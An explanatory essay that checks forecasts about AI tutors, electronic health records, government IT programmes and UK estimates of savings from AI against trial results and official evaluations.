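Most children went back to classrooms when they could. Horn describes a visitor to nearly 100 American classrooms who could not recall one without a computer screen projected onto the board. A teacher still stood at the front, addressing a class of children of the same age. But NCES's *Higher Percentage of K-12 Students Are Receiving Academic Instruction at Home* reports that the share taught at home, including through full-time virtual schools, was 5.2% in 2022–23, up from 3.7% four years earlier.

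### Where online study did spread

Higher education changed much more. A little over 12% of American college students studied entirely online in 2012, according to Campus Technology's *1 in 10 Students Enrolled Exclusively in Online Courses* (2014). Watson's *Post-secondary online learning is more developed than K-12* puts the share at 15.4% in 2017, and ConsumerAffairs' *Online high school statistics 2026* (2026) puts it at 26% in 2022, after the pandemic. Adults with jobs and children do not need a college to look after them during the day, and many could not attend a campus at all. According to Christensen's theory, they were the kind of customers to start with.

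But growth did not generally bring the savings he expected. Many universities charged as much for online courses as for those on campus, though Georgia Tech's cheap degree was an exception.

Still, online courses were common in college by the year of his deadline. On EdTech's *Alternative View* reports that 51.8% of American college students took at least one in 2019–20, a year that was mostly over before the pandemic closed campuses.

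## AI tutors, the forecasts and the trial results

Language models can hold the kind of conversation that Suppes's computer tutor needed. By the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Bill Gates and Sal Khan, whose non-profit Khan Academy offers free online lessons, were predicting that AI tutors would become as good as human ones.

### The forecasts of April 2023

Gates spoke that April at an education technology conference in San Diego. According to Gulf Today (2023), he predicted that within 18 months chatbots would help children learn to read and improve their writing, and would teach as well as people do. Ravitch (2023), in *Bill Gates says AI will teach reading better than humans*, took him to mean that AI would teach reading and writing better and more cheaply than a human.

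In the transcript he published, Gates expected AI over the next 18 months to "come in as a teacher's aide and give feedback on writing". He also expected developers to fix its weakness in maths, as ChatGPT could not reliably multiply at the time. He thought AI would become "as good a tutor as any human ever could", but he gave no date for that. Reporters combined the two statements, making his forecast sound bolder than it was. He also warned that AI would not immediately help with motivation.

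Gates's own forecast was mostly about what AI would be able to do, and it came true. By October 2024, when the 18 months ended, chatbots could comment on a pupil's essay in seconds, and OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a model that works through problems step by step and was much better at maths than its predecessors.

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) studied how to get pupils in American primary schools to use an AI reading tutor. The pupils had lesson time set aside for it but used it for only minutes a week, as Oreopoulos and Low note in *One Click Away* (2026). When human tutors encouraged them, they used it more, but their results did not improve.

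In a TED talk that same month, Khan predicted an "amazing personal tutor" for every student, according to McGraw Prize's *Sal Khan*. Khan Academy had just launched Khanmigo, a chatbot that asks guiding questions and withholds the answer. The number of students with access grew from about 40,000 in 2023 to nearly 1 million. Khan named no year, so nobody can say whether the forecast failed. But "for a lot of students, it was a non-event," he told Barnum (2026), in *Why Sal Khan's AI revolution hasn't happened yet, according to Sal Khan*. He compared Khanmigo to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom waiting for pupils to ask for help, and said that some will ask but most won't.

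Khan still expects AI to help. He writes in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that the new version of Khanmigo no longer waits to be asked, and prompts pupils to explain how they reached an answer. Khan Academy planned to give it to all its partner school districts in summer 2026, according to its *Learning in the Open*.

Some governments have set dates for bringing AI tutors into schools. In December 2025 El Salvador announced that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would reach more than a million public school pupils within two years. A month later the British government promised schools AI tutoring tools by the end of 2027, and said they could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils. Both governments gave figures for the number of pupils but said little about how much those pupils would learn.

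### Bloom's two sigma

Khan's talk relied on *The 2 Sigma Problem*, a 1984 article by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. The article reported experiments by two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, who taught children probability or map-making for about three weeks. Some children were in an ordinary class of about 30. Others, in a class of the same size, took regular quizzes and got extra help until they had grasped each unit, a method called mastery learning. The rest had the quizzes, the extra help and a tutor they shared with at most two other children.

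Researchers compare such results with an effect size:

effect size = (average score with tutoring − average score without) / standard deviation

The average tutored child scored two standard deviations (two sigma) above the average child in the ordinary class. On a test with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, that means a score of 70, higher than 98% of the ordinary class.

Mastery learning without a tutor produced a gain of one standard deviation, so tutoring itself may account for only half of the gain Bloom reported. Paul von Hippel pointed out in Education Next in 2024 that the tutored children also had to reach a higher quiz score before moving on, and that the final tests covered only the narrow topic they had just studied. Scores on standardised tests, which cover far more, are much harder to raise.

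Oreopoulos and Low put the average effect of human tutoring across many later trials at roughly 0.3 standard deviations. On the same imaginary test, that is a score of 53, better than 62% of the class. This is still a large effect for a school programme, since the education economist Matthew Kraft found in 2020 that the median programme tested in a randomised trial had an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. But anyone who forecasts a gain of two standard deviations because AI will match human tutors is predicting almost seven times the gain that human tutors usually achieve.

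### AI tutors against human tutors

When students use an AI tutor, it now teaches about as well as a person. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor while they studied for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. The AI and human tutors saw each student's mistakes on a first test but not the questions on the final one, and students learned equally well from both.

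In five British secondary schools, a maths website responded to pupils' misunderstandings with a fixed hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which Google's LearnLM model drafted replies for the tutor to check. Pupils solved 66% of problems on the next topic after chats with AI-drafted replies, 61% after chats with a human alone and 56% after a fixed hint, according to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*. At Harvard, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) compared a purpose-built AI physics tutor with a well-designed class. Students learned about twice as much with the AI tutor, though they took the test immediately afterwards.

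These results support Gates's undated forecast, at least for some subjects. In all three studies, though, somebody had arranged the tutoring, which ordinary schools have to do themselves.

### Trials in schools and universities

| Place | Participants | Length | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils | 8 weeks | +0.26 |
| Nigeria | Several hundred pupils, after school | 6 weeks | +0.31 (+0.23 in English) |
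| Tennessee | Pupils behind in maths at 18 schools | 2 school years | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| University of Maryland | 2,379 students | 1 semester | −0.37 |
| 19 universities | 7,200 students | 3 semesters | +0.32 |

In the Sierra Leone trial, described in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), researchers randomly chose half of the maths classes in each school and year group to use the Gemini chatbot in two of their four weekly lessons. Teachers set the aims and opening questions, put pupils in pairs at a shared screen, and led a discussion afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or larger than a human tutor's.

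Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in poorer countries, which implies that a typical year there adds only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations. Google's estimates also imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil who started one standard deviation above average, and about 0.06 for a pupil who started one below. Google was testing its own product, although an outside company wrote and ran the tests.

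Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank reported the Nigerian results in 2025. Secondary pupils in Benin City stayed after school twice a week to practise English with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, with teachers there to guide them. The comparison group had no after-school lessons, so some of the gain probably came from the extra hours and the teachers' help.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a similar gain, 0.33, for British pupils revising science with a tutor called Medly. But 31% of those who took the first test never took the last one, and more pupils dropped out of the comparison group than the Medly group. If the dropouts from the two groups differed, the estimate could be badly wrong.

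### Answers or hints

In the Turkish experiment that Hamsa Bastani, Alp Sungu and colleagues published in 2025, pupils did better in practice and then worse in the exam. The researchers divided nearly 1,000 secondary pupils into three groups, according to Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse*. One group practised maths with a chatbot that would give the answer, another with a version that gave only hints, and the third without AI.

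Pupils with the answer-giving chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than the group without AI, but 17% lower in the exam that followed, which they took without AI. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. That version also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, so it may have worked better partly because it was more accurate.

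Holding back answers may matter less when students want to learn. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) offered 334 university students a reward for doing well on an exam and gave some of them an AI tutor to prepare with. The tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and students who could use it freely did better than those who had to read on their own first.

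### Why the Tennessee pupils gained so little

The schools in Tennessee set aside time for Khanmigo, which gives hints, in daily small-group sessions for pupils behind in maths. Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose which year groups in each school would use both Khanmigo and Khan Academy's ordinary exercises. The other year groups carried on with teachers, worksheets and, in most schools, other maths software.

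Nearly all the pupils tried Khanmigo, but few used it regularly. The median pupil messaged it on a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the others were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. The gain per hour of practice was close to what earlier research had found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor, so the exercises alone could explain the improvement.

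In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers a higher figure from the study, 0.14. Oreopoulos and Low got this figure by dividing the second year's gain of 0.084 by 61%, the share of pupils who were still in the sessions. The adjustment is reasonable, since pupils who had caught up and left were no longer using the program. But the second year had better results than the first, and the same calculation for both years together gives 0.09. Even a gain of that size could be good value at about $15 per pupil per year, since intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars.

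Low use is an old problem with educational software. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a rule of thumb that only about 5% of pupils use a program as much as its makers recommend. LA School Report cites a Stanford study in which pupils who were meant to complete two 30-minute sessions with an AI tutor averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

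In Sierra Leone, by contrast, 69% of pupils used Gemini for at least the 12 hours that Google requested, and 97% of messages were on topic. The teacher had made the chatbot part of the lesson, whereas pupils in Tennessee could finish the exercises without opening the chat. Teachers' control may also explain the results of Goblins, a maths tutor that Barshay describes. Teachers in Arizona chose problems for their pupils, who could talk aloud to a cartoon version of the teacher. Half of the 6,000 pupils solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used Goblins less. But nobody assigned them at random, and keener pupils may have practised more.

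FutureEd reports on a trial that gave teachers an AI assistant for tasks such as planning lessons. Their pupils felt less motivated, and the pupils of weaker teachers got lower exam scores. Sungu, who also led the study, suspects that some teachers delegated work they should have done themselves.

### Two university trials with opposite results

The University of Maryland tested its AI study assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. Jing Liu and colleagues randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses in autumn 2025. Their paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Across all the courses, the gap was 0.29, which could more easily be due to chance. Students with the assistant also participated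 much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments.

The assistant seems unlikely to have caused this loss. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those used it just once. If the whole loss of 0.29 standard deviations had fallen on users, their scores would have dropped by an average of 0.29 / 0.15, or nearly two standard deviations. That is about as large as the gain Bloom reported from tutoring. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict markers could account for some of the gap. By the end of term, only two instructors had the assistant set to guide students instead of answering them directly, so it was hardly a tutor.

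In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result when they asked instructors to design their own tools. Some built coaches that questioned students about their reasoning, and others built simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term. They compared each class with its own earlier results, so a strict marker would make little difference. They counted only supervised exams that students took without AI.

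Exam results rose by 0.32 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). However, the instructors had volunteered, brought their own ideas and received regular technical help. Most instructors who receive a chatbot from their university will have none of those advantages. Nearly all the courses were in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis.

### What the trials imply for 2035

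AI is already common in American schools. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, cites a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND in which 54% of middle- and high-school pupils said they used AI for school, and 53% of English, maths and science teachers said they used it in their teaching. A forecast only that pupils would use AI has therefore largely come true in the United States. But the 54% also counts pupils who ask ChatGPT for homework answers, and their use is closer to that of the Turkish pupils who did worse than to the personal tutoring Khan described.

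Most of the trials lasted a few weeks or months, and we can't assume that gains would grow in proportion to time. Eight weeks in Sierra Leone raised scores by 0.26, but forty weeks might not raise them by 1.3, because some of the enthusiasm may fade and the easiest gains may come first. In Tennessee, pupils new to the program in its second year seemed to gain more than those who had already used it for a year, although Oreopoulos and Low consider that comparison only exploratory.

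The technology will also be much better by 2035 than GPT-4o, the 2024 model that the Maryland assistant ran on. But better explanations would not have done much for the Tennessee pupils, who rarely asked for any. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo was already good enough for keen students, but that most students did not use it as a tutor. Future tutors may be better at drawing pupils in, by speaking, watching them work or remembering what they found hard last week. Making the tutor easier to find will not be enough. When Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically beside each exercise in January 2026, the Tennessee pupils' use of it did not detectably change.

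None of the trials in schools tested whether a school could manage with fewer teachers. American public schools employed about 3.2 million teachers in 2022, roughly as many as in 2008. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of school teachers to fall by about 2% between 2024 and 2034, mainly because there will be fewer children. UNESCO estimated in 2024 that countries worldwide would need to recruit 44 million more primary and secondary teachers by 2030, over half of them to replace people leaving the profession. If Gates is right that AI will end the shortage of teachers within a decade, that estimate should start to shrink. Fewer births could also shrink it, so trials of schools with fewer teachers would be needed to show that AI was the reason.

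## Savings forecast from electronic health records and government computer systems

The Tennessee schools had a working AI tutor, but few pupils used it regularly. Some government computer systems have also disappointed because few people used them regularly. Forecast savings can also fail to appear because the supplier never delivers the system, or because the work costs as much as before even though staff use the system every day. Suppose a forecaster expects a system to save £100 million a year. If only half of the offices receive it and half of their staff use it, it saves £25 million. If using it doesn't make the work cheaper, it saves nothing.

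### How RAND arrived at $81 billion a year

An electronic health record replaces a patient's paper folder and can also warn a doctor that two drugs interact badly or that a test is overdue. In *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care*, Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues (2005), most of them at RAND, estimated that such records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. That was about 4% of US health spending at the time.

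The researchers first searched published studies for measured effects, such as nurses spending fewer hours on paperwork. They scaled these effects up to the whole country, then simulated adoption rising from about a fifth of hospitals and doctors' offices in 2004 to 90% in 2018. Where studies disagreed on the size of an effect, they repeatedly drew values from the reported range and averaged them.

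| Source of saving | Saving in the fifteenth year ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Shorter hospital stays | 34.7 |
| Nurses' administrative time | 13.7 |
| Cheaper or fewer drugs outside hospital | 11.0 |
| Other efficiencies, such as fewer repeated tests | 18.0 |
| Fewer harmful drug reactions | 4.5 |
| Total | 81.9 |

The total applies only to the last year and leaves out the cost of the systems. Efficiency savings would average $42 billion a year over the fifteen years, and hospitals and doctors would have to spend nearly $8 billion a year to get them. *The Potential Benefits and Costs of Increased Adoption of Health Information Technology* (Hillestad, 2008) put the average net saving at about $34 billion a year, less than half the widely quoted figure.

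The estimate also depended on hospitals and doctors buying systems that could exchange records, using them well, and changing how they worked. For example, saving nurses an hour of paperwork a day would cut a hospital's costs only if it then employed fewer nurses or gave them work it would otherwise have paid for. Hillestad and colleagues wrote that their figures were "not predictions of what will happen".

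Their treatment of unfavourable evidence is harder to defend. When a study found that a system had saved nothing or made things worse, they assumed the hospital had installed it badly or not finished installing it. Suppose six hospitals each save 10% and four save nothing. The average saving is 6%, but a forecaster who sets aside the four failures will forecast 10% for all ten.

Cerner, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Johnson & Johnson and Xerox sponsored the work. Cerner was one of the largest sellers of electronic records, so it stood to gain from a large savings estimate. The paper names its sponsors and explains its assumptions, so others could criticise those assumptions in detail.

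The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, criticised RAND's forecast in *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology* (2008). It objected that RAND had left out unfavourable studies, and it disputed the largest item in the table, the savings from shorter hospital stays. RAND had assumed that a stay 10% shorter would cost 10% less. But a patient who goes home a day early has usually had the same operation and scans in less time, so the saving is smaller. If shorter stays saved half as much as RAND assumed, the total would fall by about $17 billion.

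The CBO also thought the way America paid for health care would discourage savings. Most doctors and hospitals charged a fee for each service, so a doctor who used electronic records to avoid repeating a test lost the income from that test. Hillestad agreed that this was a serious obstacle, since doctors and hospitals would have to buy the systems while insurers kept most of the savings. RAND still defended its estimate, replying that it was probably too low because it left out benefits such as medical research using the records. The CBO answered in *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008) that those benefits would require much more than installing computers.

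### Nearly every hospital bought the systems

In 2009 Congress committed $25.9 billion to spreading health information technology. According to *The Effect of Adoption of an Electronic Health Record on Duplicate Testing*, hospitals and doctors who adopted an approved system could receive payments from 2011. Those without one by 2015 would lose 1% of their Medicare payments, rising to 3%.

Adoption then grew quickly. The share of US hospitals with at least a basic electronic record rose from 9% in 2008 to 98% in 2018, according to government figures in *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026). RAND's simulation, which ended in 2018, had assumed 90%. Among doctors with their own offices, the share had reached 95% by 2024, according to CDC's *NEHRS Results and Publications*. The adoption part of the estimate therefore came true, although it took large subsidies,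 and a "basic" record does less than the connected systems RAND had in mind.

In the middle of this expansion, two RAND researchers reviewed the estimate in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information* (Kellermann and Jones, 2013) and found that none of the 2005 conditions had been met. Only about 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals had even a basic electronic record. The systems could not exchange information, and Kellermann and Jones compared them to frequent-flyer cards, which tie a customer to one airline. Doctors found the systems slow and awkward, and insurers still mostly paid a fee for each service.

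The 2005 schedule projected that efficiency savings would reach $59 billion by 2013. By then, total health spending had risen from $2 trillion at the time of the estimate to $2.8 trillion. The records may still have saved money, because $59 billion is only about 2% of $2.8 trillion, and higher prices and new treatments could easily have hidden a saving of that size. But Kellermann and Jones also found that studies of individual hospitals and practices did not show the promised gains.

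They blamed the design and use of the systems, not the 2005 analysis, and thought the savings should still appear once the conditions are met. RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise of Health Information Technology* (2013) made the same argument to the press. The argument may be right, but it makes the forecast almost impossible to refute, because any hospital that saves no money can be said not to have used its system effectively.

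### Higher bills and longer days at the computer

Some hospitals earned more with electronic records. Conversable Economist's *Why has health information technology been ineffective* (2013) quotes a New York Times analysis finding that hospitals received $1 billion more from Medicare in 2010 than five years earlier, at least partly because they had changed the billing codes they used for emergency patients. Software that helps doctors record every small service also makes it easier to charge for each one, so the insurer pays more for what may be the same care.

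The effect of electronic health records on hospitals' own costs seems to depend on where the hospital is. *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Greenstein and colleagues, 2014) studied thousands of American hospitals between 1996 and 2009 and found that costs rose at first after hospitals adopted the systems. Costs fell after three years in places where many other businesses used information technology heavily. Elsewhere they were still higher after six years, possibly because those hospitals had more trouble finding skilled staff.

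Later reviews disagree about how much the systems have saved. Most of the studies with financial measures in *The Value of Electronic Health Records* found some improvement. Bronsoler, Doyle and van Reenen (2022), in *The impact of health information and communication technology on clinical quality*, conclude that the technology lowers costs and improves patients' health, but that the effects are modest so far, slow to appear and very uneven. Batt and Appelbaum (2025), in *Financialization through Health IT, Part I*, find better billing and communication but no clear savings, and argue that few studies count the full cost of upgrading the systems and retraining staff. They cite a study of 2,667 hospitals in which none of the three leading record systems had a significant positive relationship with net income. They also say that a full cost-benefit analysis is impossible because hospitals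 and suppliers keep their contract prices private. There is therefore no reliable national figure to compare with the $81 billion, but the evidence points to a much smaller amount.

Doctors' time is easier to measure, because the software records every click. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024) examined six months of data from 200,081 American doctors who used Epic, the leading record system. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, the doctors spent an average of 5.8 hours actively working in the record, about two and a half of them outside clinic hours. They spent 2.3 of the 5.8 hours writing notes. In *System-Level Factors and Time Spent on Electronic Health Records*, the median primary care doctor spent 36 minutes in the record per visit.

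Doctors wrote notes on paper too, so not all of this time is extra. But RAND assumed in its model that a doctor's office would lose 15% of its productivity for three months while staff learned the system, and then recover. *National trends in oncology specialists' EHR inbox work, 2019-2022* shows little sign of that recovery. It found that cancer specialists' time in the record rose by 16% in three years, long after most of them had learned to use it. This is partly because insurers and hospitals now ask for more documentation, as Batt and Appelbaum note. Once a form is electronic, an administrator can add another box with almost no effort, but each doctor has to fill it in for every patient.

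### The National Programme for IT

American hospitals chose their own systems, but in England the government tried to buy them centrally. In 2002 it set up the National Programme for IT to give the National Health Service (NHS) electronic patient records, electronic prescriptions and online booking of hospital appointments.

The Department of Health awarded five ten-year contracts worth about £5 billion for the most ambitious part of the programme, detailed records that hospitals and family doctors could share. The National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011) reports that suppliers were due to deliver systems to all NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals and other services) by the end of 2007 and complete them by 2010.

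The suppliers fell far short. Accenture gave up its two regions in 2006, and the government ended Fujitsu's contract in 2008. In January 2009, the Public Accounts Committee's *IT in the NHS report* found that essential systems were late or disappointed clinical staff. The committee, a group of MPs who examine public spending, also warned that taxpayers might have to pay the suppliers even if trusts refused the systems. In August 2011, the committee's chair, Margaret Hodge, said in *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS* that a "one-size-fits-all system" had proved unworkable. A month later, the government announced that it would dismantle the programme. In the end, only a limited number of trusts received the main record systems, according to Digital Health's *98 per cent of NPfIT benefits unrealised*.

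The simpler parts did better. By the end of 2007 every acute hospital trust had a digital archive for X-rays and other scans, which radiologists could use without waiting for agreement on a national patient record. The booking service started slowly. The National Audit Office found that doctors had made 63 live bookings by the end of 2004, compared with a planned 205,000. The service eventually worked, but a decade later it handled only about half of first outpatient appointments.

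In 2013 the Department of Health published its final account of the programme's costs and benefits. The programme had so far cost £7.3 billion and produced benefits worth £3.7 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Costs of NPfIT significantly greater than benefits, says Department of Health*. The department forecast that benefits over the whole life of the systems would reach £10.7 billion, slightly more than the total cost of £9.8 billion, but nearly two-thirds of those benefits had yet to appear. The National Audit Office considered the department's method sensible, but its *Review of the final benefits statement* found very considerable uncertainty about whether the remaining benefits would arrive.

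Even the £3.7 billion was partly estimated. According to Digital Health's *Trusts failed to report NPfIT benefits*, the department did not require trusts to report their gains. For electronic prescriptions and the image archives, officials had to estimate national totals from the few trusts that sent usable data. If trusts with good results were more likely to reply, the totals are too high.

Ministers then promised a paperless NHS by 2018. In UK Parliament's *NPfIT report*, the Public Accounts Committee doubted that they could deliver it after the "sorry history" of the National Programme. Ministers missed the target. In late 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline for all trusts to have an electronic patient record, NHS England announced that 90% had one.

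### GOV.UK Verify

The British government fully launched GOV.UK Verify in 2016 so that people could prove their identity online. Users chose a company, such as the Post Office or Experian, to check their documents and credit records, and could then sign in to any participating government service. The Government Digital Service, which ran Verify, forecast 25 million users by 2020.

By February 2019, Verify had 3.6 million users, or 14% of the number forecast. A National Audit Office investigation published the next month projected 5.4 million by the end of 2020. Verify remained far short of its forecast even after a rush of benefit claims during the pandemic, and the government closed it in 2023.

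Much of the shortfall came from two other forecasts that proved wrong. The Government Digital Service had expected the companies to confirm the identity of 90% of people who tried to sign up, but they confirmed only 48%. Many of the rest had too little credit history or lacked a passport or driving licence. It had also expected 46 government services to use Verify by March 2018, but a year later only 19 did. The tax authority kept its own sign-in system, so millions of taxpayers never needed a Verify account. Other departments had little reason to join a system with few users, and the lack of services in turn gave people little reason to sign up. The Government Digital Service cut its estimate of the financial benefits from £873 million to £217 million, and the National Audit Office could not confirm even the lower figure.

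### Why tax returns moved online

In 1998, when taxpayers filed about a fifth of US tax returns electronically, Congress set a goal of 80% by 2007. The share reached nearly 60% in 2007 and 80% in 2012, and is now over 90%. The target date was five years too early, which is outside Mullins's tolerance of a little under three years for a nine-year horizon. But the move to electronic filing happened much as Congress intended.

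Britain came closer to meeting its target date for online tax filing. In 2006 a government review by Lord Carter recommended that all businesses, and all individuals who were comfortable with computers, should file online by 2012. In January 2012 about 81% of on-time personal returns were filed online, and nearly all companies had to file that way.

The American tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), also saved money. Around 2010 it estimated that an electronic return cost about 20 cents to process and a paper one more than $3. The difference was mostly wages, because clerks had to open each paper return and type its figures into a computer. The IRS closed five of its ten processing centres for paper returns between 2003 and 2011.

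Electronic filing removed a specific task that the IRS was paying people to do. Electronic health records removed some clerical work, but doctors had to type more, and a doctor's hour costs far more than a file clerk's. The IRS also paid for its own system and kept the savings, whereas American hospitals bought record systems that were supposed to save insurers money.

A tax return is much simpler than a medical history because it has the same numbered boxes for everyone and one agency decides what goes in them. By the 1990s many accountants were already preparing returns on computers and posting printed copies, so filing electronically changed little about how they worked. An NHS hospital, however, had to reorganise its wards and clinics around a new record system.

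Taxpayers also had a reason to switch. Americans who filed electronically usually got their refunds within about three weeks, instead of six or more, and British taxpayers who filed online got three extra months. When persuasion was no longer enough, both governments used compulsion. Congress, for example, required most paid tax preparers to file electronically from 2011 and 2012. The managers of Verify, by contrast, could not make even the tax authority use their system.

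## Forecast savings from AI in government and health services

When taxpayers moved online, the IRS could stop paying clerks to type in paper returns. Forecasts of government savings from AI assume that it will similarly reduce staff time on thousands of tasks at once, from answering letters to writing up hospital appointments. The United Kingdom is a good test case because its government has published both forecasts and evaluations of early trials.

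### The £45 billion estimate

In January 2025 the British government estimated that fully digitising public services would bring savings and productivity gains of over £45 billion a year, which the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called "a £45bn jackpot". That was 4% to 7% of public spending, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025).

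A minister later broke down the £45 billion figure for Parliament, according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*. Simpler and more automated work would save £36 billion, cheaper online channels £4 billion, and less fraud and error £6 billion. These add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding. Officials had analysed central government, the NHS and the police, then scaled up the results to the whole public sector.

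Officials estimated that automation, the largest part of the forecast savings, would save between £36 billion and £72 billion, and they used the lower figure. They also estimated that AI could reduce "baseline spend" by 31%. They did not show how these numbers fit together, but 31% of the £240 billion public-sector pay bill is £74 billion, which is close to the top of the range, and the bottom of the range is half the top. The estimate may therefore be little more than a share of working time multiplied by the pay bill, then halved for caution.

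Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* reports some of the underlying figures, which Politico obtained through freedom of information requests. Officials judged that 62% of the work of administrative assistants, the most junior civil servants, was routine and so could be automated. For executive officers, two grades higher, the share was 48%. The savings estimate puts a value in pounds on the work that AI could do, and does not forecast how much of it departments will hand over.

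The forecast also has no date. The minister expected the savings "over the long term", after substantial investment that officials had yet to cost. Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess". She expected some easy gains at first, then many projects that might each take a team a year and a half to save 1%.

The government has since become more cautious. It left the £45 billion out of its 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets, and a Treasury minister explained that the figure was a long-term estimate (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). In May 2026 Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in the House of Lords, called it "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving" (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2026). She also said "up to" £45 billion, where the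 original review had said "over".

### The Tony Blair Institute's calculation

The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, had made a similar estimate six months before the government, but with dates. Dunton (2024), in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*, reports that the Institute expected AI to save £10 billion a year by the end of the current parliament (2029 at the latest) and £34 billion a year by the end of the next. It expected about 1.15 million jobs to go as a result.

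The method values one task at a time:

saving = hours spent on the task × share of those hours AI could save × hourly pay

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) estimates that AI could do part of the work in more than 40% of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of all working time. It puts the public sector at about 5 million full-time posts with an annual pay bill of £240 billion, so a fifth would be worth £48 billion a year before the costs of introducing AI. Suppose, for example, that a council planning officer works 1,600 hours a year at £25 an hour and spends 30% of that time drafting reports. If AI halves the drafting time, it saves 240 hours, worth £6,000, or 15% of the officer's pay.

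The middle term of the formula is the hardest to estimate, and the Institute asked GPT-4 to do it. 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research* criticised the study for relying largely on a chatbot's opinion of what AI could do. The Institute had defended the choice in its paper, arguing that ChatGPT was a form of "the wisdom of the crowd" because it had learned from a huge amount of human writing.

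That defence is weak, because averaging thousands of judgements cancels out random mistakes but not a consistent bias. If GPT-4 overstated the time saved by a quarter on every task, the true saving would be 16% of working time instead of 20%, and the estimated £48 billion would fall by about £10 billion. What GPT-4 had read about AI's effect on office work was also probably mostly predictions, made by people who had rarely measured how long such work takes. Human raters might not have done much better, since the people who scored tasks for Eloundou and colleagues also knew little about most of the jobs. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the Institute may instead have underestimated what AI can do. It is less certain still how much of the time saved would reduce government spending.

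The Institute has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, which sells software to governments. According to The Stack's *HMG sees 45 billion jackpot if it gets it right*, a commercial consultancy, Bain, produced the official review.

### Trials of AI assistants in British offices

The best-known British trial tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. About 20,000 civil servants used it between September and December 2024, and the Government Digital Service published the results in June 2025. Users estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average, or about 13 working days a year each. Microsoft based its claim that the trial was equivalent to giving 1,130 people a full year back on this figure.

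Nobody timed the work or compared users with similar colleagues who lacked Copilot. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee wrote to the civil service's chief operating officer to ask how officials had calculated the "curiously specific" number, and whether the benefits would exceed the cost of licences, training and security (House of Commons, *AI efficiencies*, 2026).

Even if the users were right, saving 26 minutes would free up 6% of a working day of seven hours and 24 minutes, while the Tony Blair Institute's forecast depends on saving 20%. A general office assistant was only part of what the Institute envisaged, but the rest would require departments to redesign how they work.

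The Department for Business and Trade did a smaller and more sceptical evaluation. It issued 1,000 Copilot licences between October and December 2024, mostly to volunteers, and also questioned staff who had no licence. Many users noticed they were saving time, but the evaluation "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity", as quoted in jsr6720's *AI net zero productivity in real office settings*. Staff without Copilot had not noticed colleagues getting more done either. In a few observed tasks, users produced slides faster than non-users but to a lower standard, and analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately.

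Copilot may still have affected productivity. The trial lasted three months, and a department that writes policy and advises exporters has no simple count of its output. Neurodiverse users were significantly more satisfied with the tool than others, and some people who spoke English as a second language said it improved their work and well-being.

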